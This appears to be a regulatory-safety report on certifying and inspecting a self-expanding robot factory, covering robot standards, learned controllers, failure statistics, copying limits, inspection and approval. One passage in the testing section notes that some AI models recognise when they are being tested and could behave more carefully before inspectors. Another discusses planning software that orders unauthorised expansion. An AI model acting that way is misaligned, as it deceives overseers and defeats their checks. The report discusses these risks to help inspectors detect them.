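Robot arms have their own standard, ISO 10218, and a new edition came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO (2025) treats as partly completed machinery because an arm has no specific use until someone fits a tool and installs it. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its maintenance and disposal. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and includes rules on contact between robots and people that used to be in a separate document.

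The old edition required roughly level d for every safety-related control function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now lists a default level for almost every function. The default is c for an emergency stop, and d for a stop triggered by a guard or scanner and for the function that limits a robot to 250 millimetres a second. A designer may choose a different level, but only after a more thorough risk assessment. In September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts under the 2006 machinery directive, so makers who follow them can presume they meet the legal requirements the standards cover. The standards will probably need a new listing under the Machinery Regulation.

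A self-expanding factory could easily have hazards outside the scope of ISO 10218. According to ISO's summary of its scope, Part 1 does not cover the hazards of handling molten metal or acids, of working in explosive atmospheres, or of movement when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A plant that casts its own gearboxes and paints its own robots might have all of these hazards.

None of three existing standards fully covers walking robots at industrial sites, according to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a British manufacturing association's notice on a proposed standard. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for service robots does not address industrial sites. The proposed ISO 25785-1 would cover robots with "actively controlled stability", which need constant control to stay upright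 and could become unstable without power.

ISO approved the project in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, with publication planned for about May 2028. The draft has reached the committee stage, when national members comment on the text. It covers only the robots and leaves their installation in a workplace to a later Part 2. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control, so a humanoid steered by remote control would need separate treatment.

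China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. Many of their other figures concern performance. For example, a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, so a robot that meets the target could still fail to grasp one battery in ten.

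Until ISO 25785-1 appears, an assessor has to work out the hazards of a humanoid from the general standards. Stopping is the hardest hazard to assess because a humanoid may fall when the power goes off, whereas an ordinary robot arm has brakes that hold it still. Mint describes an 80-kilogram model from the German company Neura that tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Other makers put the robot on a heavy wheeled base. For either design, the assessor should ask for stop tests on slopes, with a full load, with a low battery and with a failed joint, and should keep people out of falling range until the robot is down.

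### Controllers that learn

Certifying a robot is harder still if a neural network controls its movements. Memmesheimer and colleagues write that an outside assessor usually reviews the design documents or source code and then tests the machine. Both steps are less informative for a learned controller. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a reviewer cannot read as rules. Tests cover only the scenes that someone thought of, and correct behaviour in two similar scenes does not guarantee it in a third.

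The usual reliability calculations do not help much either. They start from component failure rates and, according to a draft ISO report on the method, assume that those rates are constant. That suits electronic parts that fail at random. But a neural network can misclassify a kneeling technician as a crate when no part has failed, and it may repeat the error whenever the scene recurs, in every robot that runs the same software.

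Learned controllers are also some way from meeting industry's wider needs. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 of them against 149 criteria for factory use, including safety, speed of response and ease of integration. Even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model did much of the scoring, although the researchers checked its method against expert judgments. The scores may also miss features that a product has but its published description leaves out.

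Designers usually keep learned controllers out of safety functions, a practice that European machinery law also encourages. The learned controller only proposes a movement. A simpler system, with its own sensors and processor, measures the robot's speed, force and position, and slows or stops the robot if any of these passes a fixed limit. A technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC, 2024) includes this arrangement among the ways to use AI in safety-critical equipment. More detailed guidance is still in preparation.

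Engineers can test the simpler system against precise requirements. Tests for certain laser scanners that detect people include black cylinders that reflect only 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an outside body had certified the safety functions of its fenceless arm to level d. The arm can move at up to 10 metres a second and uses proximity sensing to slow down near people. It is fixed in place, though, so it does not fall when it stops.

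A separate safety system protects people even from behaviour that nobody predicted, as long as the danger comes from a robot's speed, force or location. The system can also stay the same when the AI changes. But many hazards in a robot factory have other causes. A robot with a loose shoulder joint can stay within every speed limit until its arm falls off. A robot can slowly and gently stack batteries in front of a fire exit, or build a wall without the steel that the drawings require. To control these hazards, the plant needs inspections of finished work, checks on plans before robots carry them out, and ordinary fire protection.

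An Nvidia director told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint carried, that a robot's safety system and the AI that does its work should frequently exchange more detailed information. This could prevent needless stops, which cost money and give staff a reason to disable safeguards. But every extra connection is another way for a fault or an intruder to affect both systems. An assessor should accept this design only if the basic limits still work when the AI sends false information.

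### How many hours without a failure?

Engineers can calculate the reliability of a conventional safety function from its parts and how they are connected. For a learned controller, the main alternative is to run it and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so after N hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/N.

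Showing a rate below one failure per million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, or 4.5 months in the example plant. Showing a rate below one per 10 million takes 30 million failure-free hours, or 3.75 years. If one failure occurs, the plant needs about 4.7 million hours, rather than 3 million, to support the one-per-million claim.

These times assume a constant 1,000 robots. If the fleet doubled every year, the plant would collect 30 million hours in about 22 months, but it would have 3,600 robots by then. The evidence would arrive after most of the expansion it was supposed to justify. A regulator could accept a weaker claim at first and keep people away from the robots until the evidence improved.

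The hours also have to be relevant. A year of work in an empty hall provides no evidence about whether a robot would notice a person. To test that, the operator has to stage approaches, and by the same arithmetic, 3,000 approaches without a miss show only that the robot misses fewer than about one in 1,000. Running 1,000 identical robots on the same task all day also gives much less information than the formula suggests, because they rarely encounter anything new.

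A software update can restart the count of operating hours, because the new version may fail in new ways. If the operator changed the controller every month, each version would run for about 667,000 hours on 1,000 robots. Even with no failures, that would support only an upper limit of 4.5 failures per million hours, which falls short of level d. Trying an update on 50 robots for a month is worthwhile, but it gives only about 33,000 hours and would reliably reveal only failures that occur more than about 90 times per million hours.

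Restarting from zero after every change would be too strict, because an operator might leave a known fault unrepaired rather than lose months of evidence. If the safety system runs on separate hardware that the update cannot reach, its record should still count, unless the update makes the robots move in ways that place new demands on it. This is a practical reason to keep safety functions simple and separate.

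### Faults that spread through copying

How a fault spreads in a self-expanding factory depends on where it starts. Suppose one of the first 1,000 robots has a badly calibrated arm, and every robot it builds inherits the error and passes it on. If each robot builds one more a year, 8 of the 8,000 robots will have the fault after three years, which is still 0.1% of the fleet. If the error is in the shared design file, all 7,000 new robots will have it. Assessors should therefore spend most of their effort on what the robots have in common, such as design files, software, test rigs and measuring tools.

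Small errors can also add up. If robots in each generation make a gauge by copying the previous one, and every copy is 0.02 millimetres longer than the gauge it was copied from, the tenth copy will be 0.2 millimetres too long. Each gauge would still closely match the one before it. A reference gauge from an outside laboratory would prevent this, because the plant could compare every generation's gauge with the same object.

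Safety parts need special care because they often work in pairs, and one fault can disable both. Suppose a robot has two brakes, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail together about once in a million demands. If one failure in 20 has a cause that affects both brakes, such as a faulty robot that assembled them, they fail together about 50 times in a million demands.

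ISO 13849 covers failures that have a shared cause, but only within one machine's control system. Keyence's *PL Parameters* explains that designers score their measures against such failures and need at least 65 points. The score does not depend on who built the parts, or on whether the same robot built a brake and the equipment that tested it. A self-expanding factory should buy its most important safety parts from outside suppliers or test the ones it makes on equipment that its own robots did not build.

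Software might also order more expansion than the owners wanted. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories keep expanding and using up resources after a war because nobody can tell them it is over. No real factory is known to have done this, and the more likely causes are ordinary. Software with a target of no late deliveries might order another hall because no rule forbids it, or a network fault might send one approved order five times.

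The standard risk graph is of little use here because it starts with an injury to a person, and an unwanted factory hall may hurt nobody for months. The assessor could still treat an unauthorised building order as a hazardous event. The safeguard would be a separate system that releases materials and power only for orders signed by a named person, and accepts each order only once. The planning software should have no way to change this system.

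### Limits on copying

A plant's designers can also make unwanted copying difficult. Freitas and Merkle helped draft guidelines for this in 1999 and 2000, intended for molecule-sized machines. The guidelines recommend that self-copying devices depend on artificial "vitamins" or on instructions broadcast from outside, have termination dates, and leave audit trails. They also recommend encrypting a device's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it completely. Freitas and Merkle argue that supplied materials and broadcast instructions together remove almost any possibility of copying outside a controlled setting. The concern with a robot factory is instead that it might copy itself too often inside its own fence, where these limits are less certain to work.

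| Limit | How it stops copying | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied parts | The plant cannot finish a robot without a part that it cannot make | A stockpile, a second supplier or a redesign that avoids the part |
| Instructions from outside | Robots receive each building step from a remote server and keep no full plan | Someone records the instructions, or the planning AI controls the server |
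| Fixed quota | Production stops after a set number of robots | Someone resets the counter, or the plant builds a model that the quota does not cover |

The need for supplied parts is the strongest of these limits because it is physical, but a few lorryloads could keep the example plant growing for years. Instructions from outside are easy to stop at short notice, but an intruder who controlled the server that sends them could direct every robot at once. Anyone who obtains the password can change a quota set in ordinary software.

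The limits would work better together. Each robot could need a safety controller, bought from an outside supplier, that stays locked until an outside body issues a code for that unit. An operator with approval for 1,000 more robots would receive 1,000 codes. Stockpiled controllers would be useless without codes, and a stolen code would start only one robot. The plant could still make presses or crude machines without the controller, so someone would have to count those. The codes also would not make the robots already at work any safer.

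Some limits can create hazards. A robot that shuts down suddenly on its termination date while carrying a load or holding up a beam could hurt someone. Expiry should therefore prevent the robot from starting another job but let it finish the current one safely. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines "a bit too cautious", though he added that they could be relaxed later. Limits are much easier to include in a factory's design than to add afterwards, when thousands of robots would need new controllers.

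### The safety case

The operator can combine all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The safety case should begin with a claim narrow enough to test, such as that 1,000 robots of a named model, running a named software version, can work safely in a named hall while up to 12 technicians visit. More specific claims then support this main claim.

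| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach a moving robot unnoticed | Tests of the gates and scanners at every entrance | A robot cuts a new opening for a conveyor |
| Every robot can stop without endangering anyone | Stop tests with heavy loads, low batteries and failed joints | An update to the balancing software |
| Safety parts work as designed | Tests on equipment from outside the plant | The same robot builds a part and its tester |
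| The plant cannot grow without permission | Trials with forged, repeated and expired orders | The planning software gains access to the permission system |

The last column matters most in a plant that keeps changing, because it lists the events that should reopen the case. On present evidence, the strongest case would be for halls that people enter only when the robots are stopped and powered off. Until at least 2028, a case for humanoids working beside people would have to rely on tests that each company designed for itself.

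A safety case can also make a plant seem safer than it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. An operator could make the same mistake after a first year without accidents with 1,000 robots. Before start-up, the regulator should give the case to engineers who do not work for the operator and ask them to find a way the plant could kill someone.

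## Inspecting a plant that runs without workers

An inspector must check whether the plant matches the description in its safety case, at a site that may have no staff to show them in. No regulator has inspected a self-expanding factory, but Australian regulators have published guidance on mines with driverless trucks and drills, and nuclear regulators have learned how much of an inspection they can do remotely. An inspection of the example plant could use lessons from both.

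| Step | What the inspector checks | What counts as failure | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety case, site plan, serial numbers, software versions, recent changes | A missing document, or two that disagree about what is on the site | Machine safety |
| Entry | Whether staff can make a hall safe and keep it safe | A robot can move, or someone can restart it, while people are inside | Electrical isolation and rescue |
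| Physical checks | Guards, scanners, stop circuits, exits, battery stores | A bypassed safeguard, a blocked exit or an unlisted machine | Mechanical and fire safety |
| Functional tests | Reactions to a stop, a power cut, an intruder and forbidden orders | Unsafe movement or unauthorised work | Robotics and control systems |
| Records | Software, logs, purchases and electricity use | A gap or mismatch that nobody can explain | Software forensics and stock auditing |
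| Interviews | Whether staff understand the plant and can overrule its software | Nobody on duty can stop a hall or explain the last extension | Interviewing, and how people work with automation |
| Findings | Which machines share each fault, and who must correct it | A correction with no deadline or no retest | Safety law and clear writing |

Few people have all these skills. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, recently worked with companies on two uses of AI to analyse images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) concludes that companies and regulators both need to combine specialist knowledge of AI with a deep understanding of the job the AI does. A sensible minimum team for the example plant would be a machine-safety engineer, a control-software specialist and someone who can audit stock records.

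### Documents and safe entry

*Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned* (Franke, 2022) describes how inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) request documents from a plant several weeks before a visit. At a plant that doubles every year, a six-week-old list of robots would be missing about 8% of the robots. The operator should therefore send a new list on the morning of the visit and explain every difference from the earlier one.

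The rest of the request could follow *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum. Under the code, a company that wants to use driverless machines submits a plan that covers the system's limits, the areas where it will work, its backup systems, and the procedures for emergencies and for investigating failures. A self-expanding factory should add the number of robots it has approval to build, the parts it buys and its electricity readings.

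People still enter factories that run without workers. The New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) notes that people go into driverless zones to inspect, maintain and repair machines. It says mines should assess how a person will approach a machine and isolate it from its energy sources. A factory designed for robots may also lack lights, handrails or a clear path to an exit, so the inspector should ask about these before agreeing to enter.

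The operator should clear one hall at a time. Humanoids should sit down or lean on a support before they lose power. Staff then isolate the fixed machines, and each visitor adds a personal padlock. The risks listed in the Western Australian code include remote restarts by someone who cannot see the machine's surroundings, so nobody in the control room should be able to restart the hall while the padlocks are on. The code also recommends that someone from the autonomous operation brief emergency crews and, if necessary, escort them. An inspector needs the same help. If staff can't make a hall safe, the inspector should stay outside and record the failure as a serious finding, since a technician or firefighter would face the same danger.

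Once inside, the inspector can notice things that the plant's sensors do not measure. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that operators who are moved away from machines can no longer use sight, hearing, touch and smell to catch a developing problem. A hot bearing or a smell of solvent may be the first sign of a fire.

Inspectors should also trace the stop circuits by hand. Safe to Work, an Australian trade magazine, reports that the same regulator visited several sites where crushing and screening machines were running with their emergency-stop cords bypassed. Workers had done this with plugs or switches meant for moving the machines between jobs. A document review would probably have missed the bypass, because the stop system existed and its drawings could have been correct.

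### Testing how the plant reacts

Six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what evidence they want from autonomous machines at a workshop at the University of Manchester on 2 September 2024. They were the Health and Safety Executive, ONR, the Environment Agency, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and the Rail Safety and Standards Board. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence should cover both normal operation and fallback modes, come from simulations as well as physical tests, and show that human operators can intervene and that the safety system is independent of the AI. The workshop dealt with inspection robots, and its report does not attribute requests to individual bodies, so it is a guide to regulators' thinking rather than an agreed standard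 for factories.

An inspector can test whether the robots' safety stop works independently of the planning AI by switching off the AI, or sending it false information, and checking that the robots still stop for an obstacle. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a separate stop function for a nuclear inspection robot, designed to halt the robot if an obstacle came within 5 centimetres. The researchers used mathematical methods to check the function's decisions in every situation the program could represent, then tested the robot in simulation and in a laboratory. But in the simulated design, the stop function and the navigation software used the same laser data. An inspector who finds this arrangement in a factory should cover the laser and check that the robot stops.

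The five main site tests should start at low speed in one empty hall and extend to the linked plant only after the robots pass them in the hall.

To test the emergency stop, the inspector presses one button and times how long each robot, conveyor and press takes to stop. The plant fails if any machine keeps moving when it should stop, any robot drops its load, or anything restarts as soon as someone resets the button. The test is much harder for a large plant to pass. If each of 1,000 robots independently has a 99.9% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stop is only 37%.

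To test how the plant handles a loss of power or network, staff cut the network, then the mains supply, then both. With a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, a robot that draws 1 kilowatt could keep working for two hours after the mains is cut. Under the Western Australian code, a driverless mine should be at least as safe as a conventional one even when communications fail. At the factory, robots should safely finish or abandon their current step and then wait. The inspector should also watch what happens when the network returns, because a queue of old orders could set hundreds of robots moving at once.

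To test whether the robots detect a person in their area, the inspector uses dummies, never volunteers. Memmesheimer and colleagues tested a litter-collecting robot with simple shapes representing a five-year-old child standing and squatting, along with a hiking pole and the chrome leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected the objects in most trials but missed the grill leg in at least one. For a factory, the dummies should include an adult kneeling behind a pallet and one lying on the floor. The inspector should repeat the test in every operating mode, because a robot may move faster in some modes than in others. The litter robot was faster under remote control than when it drove itself, and at the higher speed it exceeded the acceptable impact force.

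To test whether a robot stays within its permitted area, control-room staff order it to a point just beyond the boundary, with the space on the other side empty. The robot fails the test if it crosses the boundary or if the log has no record of the attempt. The inspector should then compare the boundary in the software with the walls and floor markings, since robots may have moved a wall after someone drew the map.

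The inspector should test whether the plant will build more robots than its approval allows. If the plant has approval for 1,000 new robots, the inspector orders one more through the ordinary planning system. The inspector should also try disguising the order, for example as a replacement for a robot that still works. The plant fails if it releases any material for the extra robot. A person should be ready to cancel the order so that a failed test does not enlarge the factory.

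| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Every linked machine stopped once, with that day's work in progress | Whether a fault in a shared part could block the next signal |
| Loss of power and network | The plant reaches a safe state after a complete cut | Slow, partial or corrupted communications |
| Person or dummy | The sensors detect that shape from that direction | Other postures, clothing and lighting |
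| Leaving the area | The controls reject that order | A robot with a wrong estimate of its own position |
| Too many robots | The controls block that request by that route | Someone with higher access who raises the limit, or machines that nobody counts |

Some AI models released in 2026 show signs of recognising when they are being tested. A robot controlled by such a model might behave more carefully around an inspector's dummy than around a technician on an ordinary night, so inspectors should check good test results against records of ordinary operation. If robots stop two metres from the dummy but the logs show them passing technicians at half a metre, the inspector should give more weight to the logs. Running tests at random times, through the same channels as normal work, would also help. A simple safety controller that cuts the power at a fixed distance does not have this problem,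 which is another reason to keep such controllers separate from the AI.

Inspectors can also use incident reports filed between visits. The Western Australian code treats an incident as reportable if a driverless machine fails to stop, moves without a command or breaches its area because of a malfunction, but not if it only fails to start. A factory regulator could use the same distinction and compare the operator's reports with the robots' fault logs.

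### Checking the software and the logs

A test result applies only to the software that was running at the time, and that information is easily lost. In trials by Memmesheimer and colleagues, a panel tested robots for safety under controlled conditions, then decided not to repeat the tests in public places on the grounds that the robots had not changed. But the robots were under continuous development and the panel had not systematically recorded their software versions, so nobody can now use version numbers to confirm that the software was the same.

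Software is usually identified by a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The assessor keeps the hash of the approved version, and the inspector compares it with the hash of the version on the robot. The comparison should include the AI's learned parameters and the robot's safety settings, because a change to either can alter the robot's behaviour while the main program stays the same.

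Altered software could display the old version number, so a better check uses a small security chip that calculates the software's hash as the robot starts and signs the result. The inspector supplies a random number for the chip to include in its response, so that nobody can play back an old reply. Because this check shows only what the robot loaded at start-up, the inspector should also copy the software from storage on a sample of robots and calculate the hash on separate equipment. If an AI model on another company's server directs the robots, that company needs to supply a signed record of the version in use.

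The signed replies can cover the whole fleet, but an inspector can check only a sample by hand. If 50 of the 1,000 robots had the wrong software, a random sample of 57 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 10 had it, the inspector would need to check about 258 for the same chance. A larger plant needs only a slightly larger sample if the same share of robots is affected. With 8,000 robots and 5% affected, 59 would be enough. The inspector must choose the robots, because an operator could pick ones with the right software.

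A matching hash does not prove that the software is still safe. ONR warns that planned upgrades and gradual shifts in data can undermine earlier assurance, although not every change requires a complete reassessment. Brighter lights in a new hall might confuse a robot's vision system without changing any file. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, argue similarly that a hash can help show that nobody has altered a test certificate, but not that the test was valid or the tester competent. They propose permissions that each cover one robot, one kind of task and one site. An inspector who found an approved robot doing unapproved work could then record a clear breach, even if the robot's software was correct.

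Logs need a different check because the main danger is a missing entry. Each entry can carry a number and the hash of the entry before it, so that deleting one from the middle breaks the chain. An operator could still rewrite the entire chain undetected unless it sends the latest hash to the regulator every day. Even an unbroken chain will not show an event that the system never recorded, so the inspector should create some known events, such as opening a gate at 10:14 and pressing a stop button at 10:20, and look for them in the log afterwards. The inspector can also compare the gate log with the maintenance firm's invoices. If the firm charged for 40 visits and the log shows 31, the operator should be asked about the other nine. Inspections should also take place before records are deleted, since European law lets companies delete some safety data after a year.

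### Matching robots, parts and electricity

Two honest counts of the same activity can differ widely. In Memmesheimer and colleagues' park trial, the litter robot's log listed 219 items from a 41-minute run, while the panel counted 23 because it included only the litter it had scattered. The log included cigarette ends already in the park and some rotten leaves that the software had misclassified. An inspector should therefore agree with the operator on what counts as a robot, a part and a replacement before comparing figures.

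Suppose the example plant reports that it started its first year with 1,000 robots, built 1,160 and scrapped 160 that had worn out. It should now have 2,000. Each new robot needs 3.5 kg of purchased parts. If the fleet grew steadily, it should have worked about 11.5 million hours and, at 1 kilowatt per robot, used about 11.5 million kilowatt-hours.

Before the count, staff park the robots and lock the doors between halls so that no robot is counted twice. The inspector checks each robot's serial number and attaches a numbered seal. At 15 seconds a robot, one person would need more than eight hours to count all 2,000. To work out how many parts the plant used, the inspector adds purchases to the opening stock and subtracts the closing stock. A meter on the charging stations measures electricity use.

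| Item | Expected from the operator's report | Found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on site | 2,000 | 2,000 | None |
| Bought-in parts used | 4.06 tonnes | 4.55 tonnes | 0.49 tonnes, enough for 140 robots |
| Electricity for robots | 11.5 million kWh | 12.0 million kWh | 0.5 million kWh, or about 4% |

The robot count is correct, but the plant has used 12% more parts than it should have. There may be an innocent explanation. Some parts may have been damaged during assembly, used to repair older robots, or left in half-finished robots that count as neither stock nor output. The invoices might also include the weight of packaging. Robots that carried slightly heavier loads than expected could easily account for the extra 4% of electricity.

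The parts could also have gone into 140 undeclared robots, a hidden stockpile or machines that the plant had no approval to build. If the plant had built 140 extra robots at a steady pace through the year and put them to work, they would have used about 0.5 million kWh. The figures are therefore consistent with extra robots that worked on site and left shortly before the count, but they fit wasted parts and heavy loads equally well. Robots that left as soon as they were finished would explain the missing parts but not the electricity.

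Inspectors could use serial numbers to check for undeclared robots. If every robot needs one bought-in safety controller, the inspector can compare the serial numbers on the supplier's delivery list with those on the controllers in robots, stores and scrap bins. If every controller is found, the plant is unlikely to have built undeclared robots of the approved design, though it could still have used the other parts in different machines. If, say, 140 are missing, the inspector should check lorry records, gate cameras and the counter on the final test rig, and count the robots again without warning. Operators should also weigh their scrap so that the parts accounts include waste. The remaining errors should then produce a surplus in some years and a shortage in others, so inspectors should look more closely at a plant that loses parts every year.

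### Interviews and findings

At the example plant, the inspector should speak separately to the control-room staff and to the visiting technicians, who may know about faults that were never logged. The inspector can ask the control-room staff to show how to stop one hall, describe the last time a person overruled the software, and explain why the plant needed its latest extension. If their answer to every question is to call the software supplier, the operator does not control its own plant. The inspector can also ask the planning AI for its reasons, but should treat the reply as a lead to check against the orders and logs.

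For each finding, the inspector should list the affected serial numbers, the software version, the evidence and the operator's deadline for fixing the fault. The inspector should also record whether the fault lies in one robot or in something the robots share. The example plant adds dozens of robots a month, so a finding about a shared design must also cover robots not yet built. Once the operator reports a fix, the inspector repeats the failed test, because a revised document does not prove that anyone has changed the machine.

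### Visits, sensors and inspection robots

An announced visit gives the operator time to gather records, bring in technicians and prepare a hall for entry, but also time to tidy up or move robots. A surprise visit shows the plant as it normally runs, but an inspector who arrives at an unstaffed site may find nobody able to let them in safely. The regulator could announce the day and keep the choice of halls, robots and tests secret. For surprise visits, it could require the operator to be able to make any hall safe within a few hours.

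Resident inspectors avoid most of this difficulty because they are always nearby. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, which dates from the late 1970s, places at least two at each American nuclear plant. They visit control rooms, read logbooks and watch tests and repairs every day. A resident at the example plant would see new halls as they opened and could count robots at any time. However, posting residents ties up inspectors when regulators are short of them, and a resident may grow too friendly with the staff. Resident inspection would make most sense at large plants that are doubling quickly.

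The pandemic gave the NRC an unplanned trial of remote inspection. In April 2020, it told resident inspectors to visit once every three days and postponed on-site inspections by staff from other offices. Inspectors followed plant conditions through the operators' databases, and some relied on photographs and videos taken by the operators. They postponed a few procedures that they could not carry out under the restrictions. Franke's working group found that many team inspections ran past their scheduled end, partly because inspectors had trouble completing the work with the information available. It concluded that in-person inspection was still the most effective method for most of the NRC's work. The agency's inspector general, NRC OIG, judged that the NRC had adapted successfully but wanted it to consider whether the changes had affected what inspections found.

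One foreign regulator told Franke's group that it suspected its remote inspections had worked because its inspectors already knew the staff and the plants. Inspectors could rely less on such familiarity at a new factory, and less still as more halls opened after their last visit. Another foreign regulator told the group that it had some inspectors on site while colleagues in the office read documents and sent them questions to check. This would suit a robot factory well, since software specialists could examine the logs while an engineer checked the machines.

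Permanent sensors could monitor the plant between visits. A sealed electricity meter, a camera at the goods entrance and a counter on the final test rig would cost far less than a resident inspector, and could reveal a burst of growth within days. They measure only what passes them, so an operator could avoid the camera by using another door. The regulator should own the sensors or seal them, and receive the data directly.

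Robots can inspect places that are unsafe for people. Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear clean-up site, has used a four-legged robot there, controlled by operators at a science park. World Nuclear News' *Drone test flights prove possibilities for use in fusion* describes the first drone inspection flights at the Joint European Torus, a former fusion experiment in Oxfordshire, in late 2025. The drone flew in a training facility before approaching the real machine. Both trials show that the equipment works in difficult places, but site operators ran them for their own purposes, so they don't show that a regulator could rely on what an operator's robot recorded.

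An inspector who sends a robot into a factory hall should bring their own, or at least control its camera and route. If the operator supplies the pictures, the inspector can ask someone to place a card with a random number in view, which makes it harder to pass off an old recording as live. Errors in AI or mapping could also cause an inspection robot to skip part of its work, as the group that discussed nuclear sites at the Manchester workshop warned. Before relying on an inspection robot to count the example plant's fleet, the regulator should hide a known number of robots in a hall and check how many the inspection robot finds.

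## Approving expansion and design changes

An inspection shows what a plant was like on one day, but an approval has to hold for months or years. The example plant adds about 13 robots in its first week and about 27 a week a year later. Its operator may also update software, redesign parts and rearrange halls. If the plant had 1,000 robots when a regulator began a six-month assessment, and growth continued in the meantime, it would have about 1,400 by the time the regulator approved it.

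A rule that allowed any change small enough to look harmless would not keep a factory safe, because small changes add up. If each week's change lengthened the robots' stopping distance by 1%, no single change would cause alarm, but after a year the distance would be 68% longer. Changes that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. A heavier gripper and a smoother floor coating might each be acceptable, but a robot with the heavier gripper might slide through a doorway on the smoother floor. A year of weekly changes makes 1,326 possible pairs, far more than anyone would test.

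### Four methods of approval

A regulator can approve each machine, approve a design and check that the copies match it, approve the maker's quality system, or approve a range of changes in advance. European machinery law already uses the first three methods for some high-risk machines. Unlike an ordinary factory, a self-expanding one may add its own faulty products to its production line, so the regulator also needs a method that catches faults in the machines that will make and test the next ones.

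To compare the workloads, suppose that one engineer can examine one robot a day, or 200 a year.

| Method | Outside work at the example plant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine | 1,000 examinations in the first year, 16,000 in the fifth | Hazards that arise only when machines work together |
| Design, with checks on copies | One full examination of each design, plus samples of the copies | Errors that build up as robots copy one another's tools |
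| Quality system | Regular audits and surprise visits | A faulty design that a well-run plant copies perfectly |
| Range of change | A long review at the start, then checks whenever the plant reaches a limit | Changes and combinations that nobody foresaw |

Examining each machine would take five engineers in the first year and 80 in the fifth, for the new robots alone. This is the best way to find a fault in a single robot, but it does not show how 2,000 robots behave in the same corridors. It makes more sense for the few machines that all the others depend on, such as test rigs and reference gauges.

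Approving a design costs far less than inspecting every machine built from it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the notified body that examines a design may disregard the parts of the technical file that describe how the maker will match production to the design and keep a series of machines compliant. The maker then checks the copies itself. That is reasonable when the production line stays the same. In a self-expanding factory, the line consists partly of earlier copies, so the examiner could skip the documents that show whether copying works. A regulator that relied on this method would also have to test samples of the copies.

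Approval of the quality system deals directly with copying. The notified body visits the premises as part of its audit, and it may arrive unannounced and test products. The maker must report any intended change to the system, and the body decides whether to reassess it. The regulation does not specify whether adding 1,000 new robots to the assembly line counts as such a change. It should if the robots build or test safety parts, since they are then part of the equipment that the auditors approved.

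A regulator can also approve a range of changes in advance, which moves most of the work to the start. The operator describes the changes it expects, the tests each must pass and the limits it will respect. Changes within those limits then need no new application. No other method is fast enough for weekly changes, but this one depends on the operator's foresight, and on its honesty when it runs the tests alone. A sensible regulator would combine methods by examining each robot design once, auditing the system that copies it, and approving a range of changes for growth and software.

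### Change control plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-developed system of this kind, for medical devices that use AI. A maker that changes a device already on sale generally has to file a new submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2022 law lets makers instead include an optional "predetermined change control plan" in their application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains its current advice on these plans.

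FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers on an earlier version of the same guidance, explains the three parts of a plan. The last column of the table shows how a factory regulator might adapt them.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | Possible equivalent at the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change in detail, including whether it happens automatically and whether every device gets it | Up to 1,000 more robots of the approved model, in two named halls |
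| Modification protocol | How the maker will manage data, retrain the software, test the result against limits fixed in advance, and release the update | Stop tests, sample sizes and pass marks for the added robots |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the effect of all of them together | Traffic, fire, repairs and escape routes with all 2,000 robots at work |

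The FDA recommends that a plan for changing a device's software include only a small number of changes, each specific enough to check, and a table linking every change to its tests. Each change should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and keep it within its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining the software on new data from the same kind of patient, or accepting the same type of signal from a new source. Software may update itself under a plan, though the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries on these updates.

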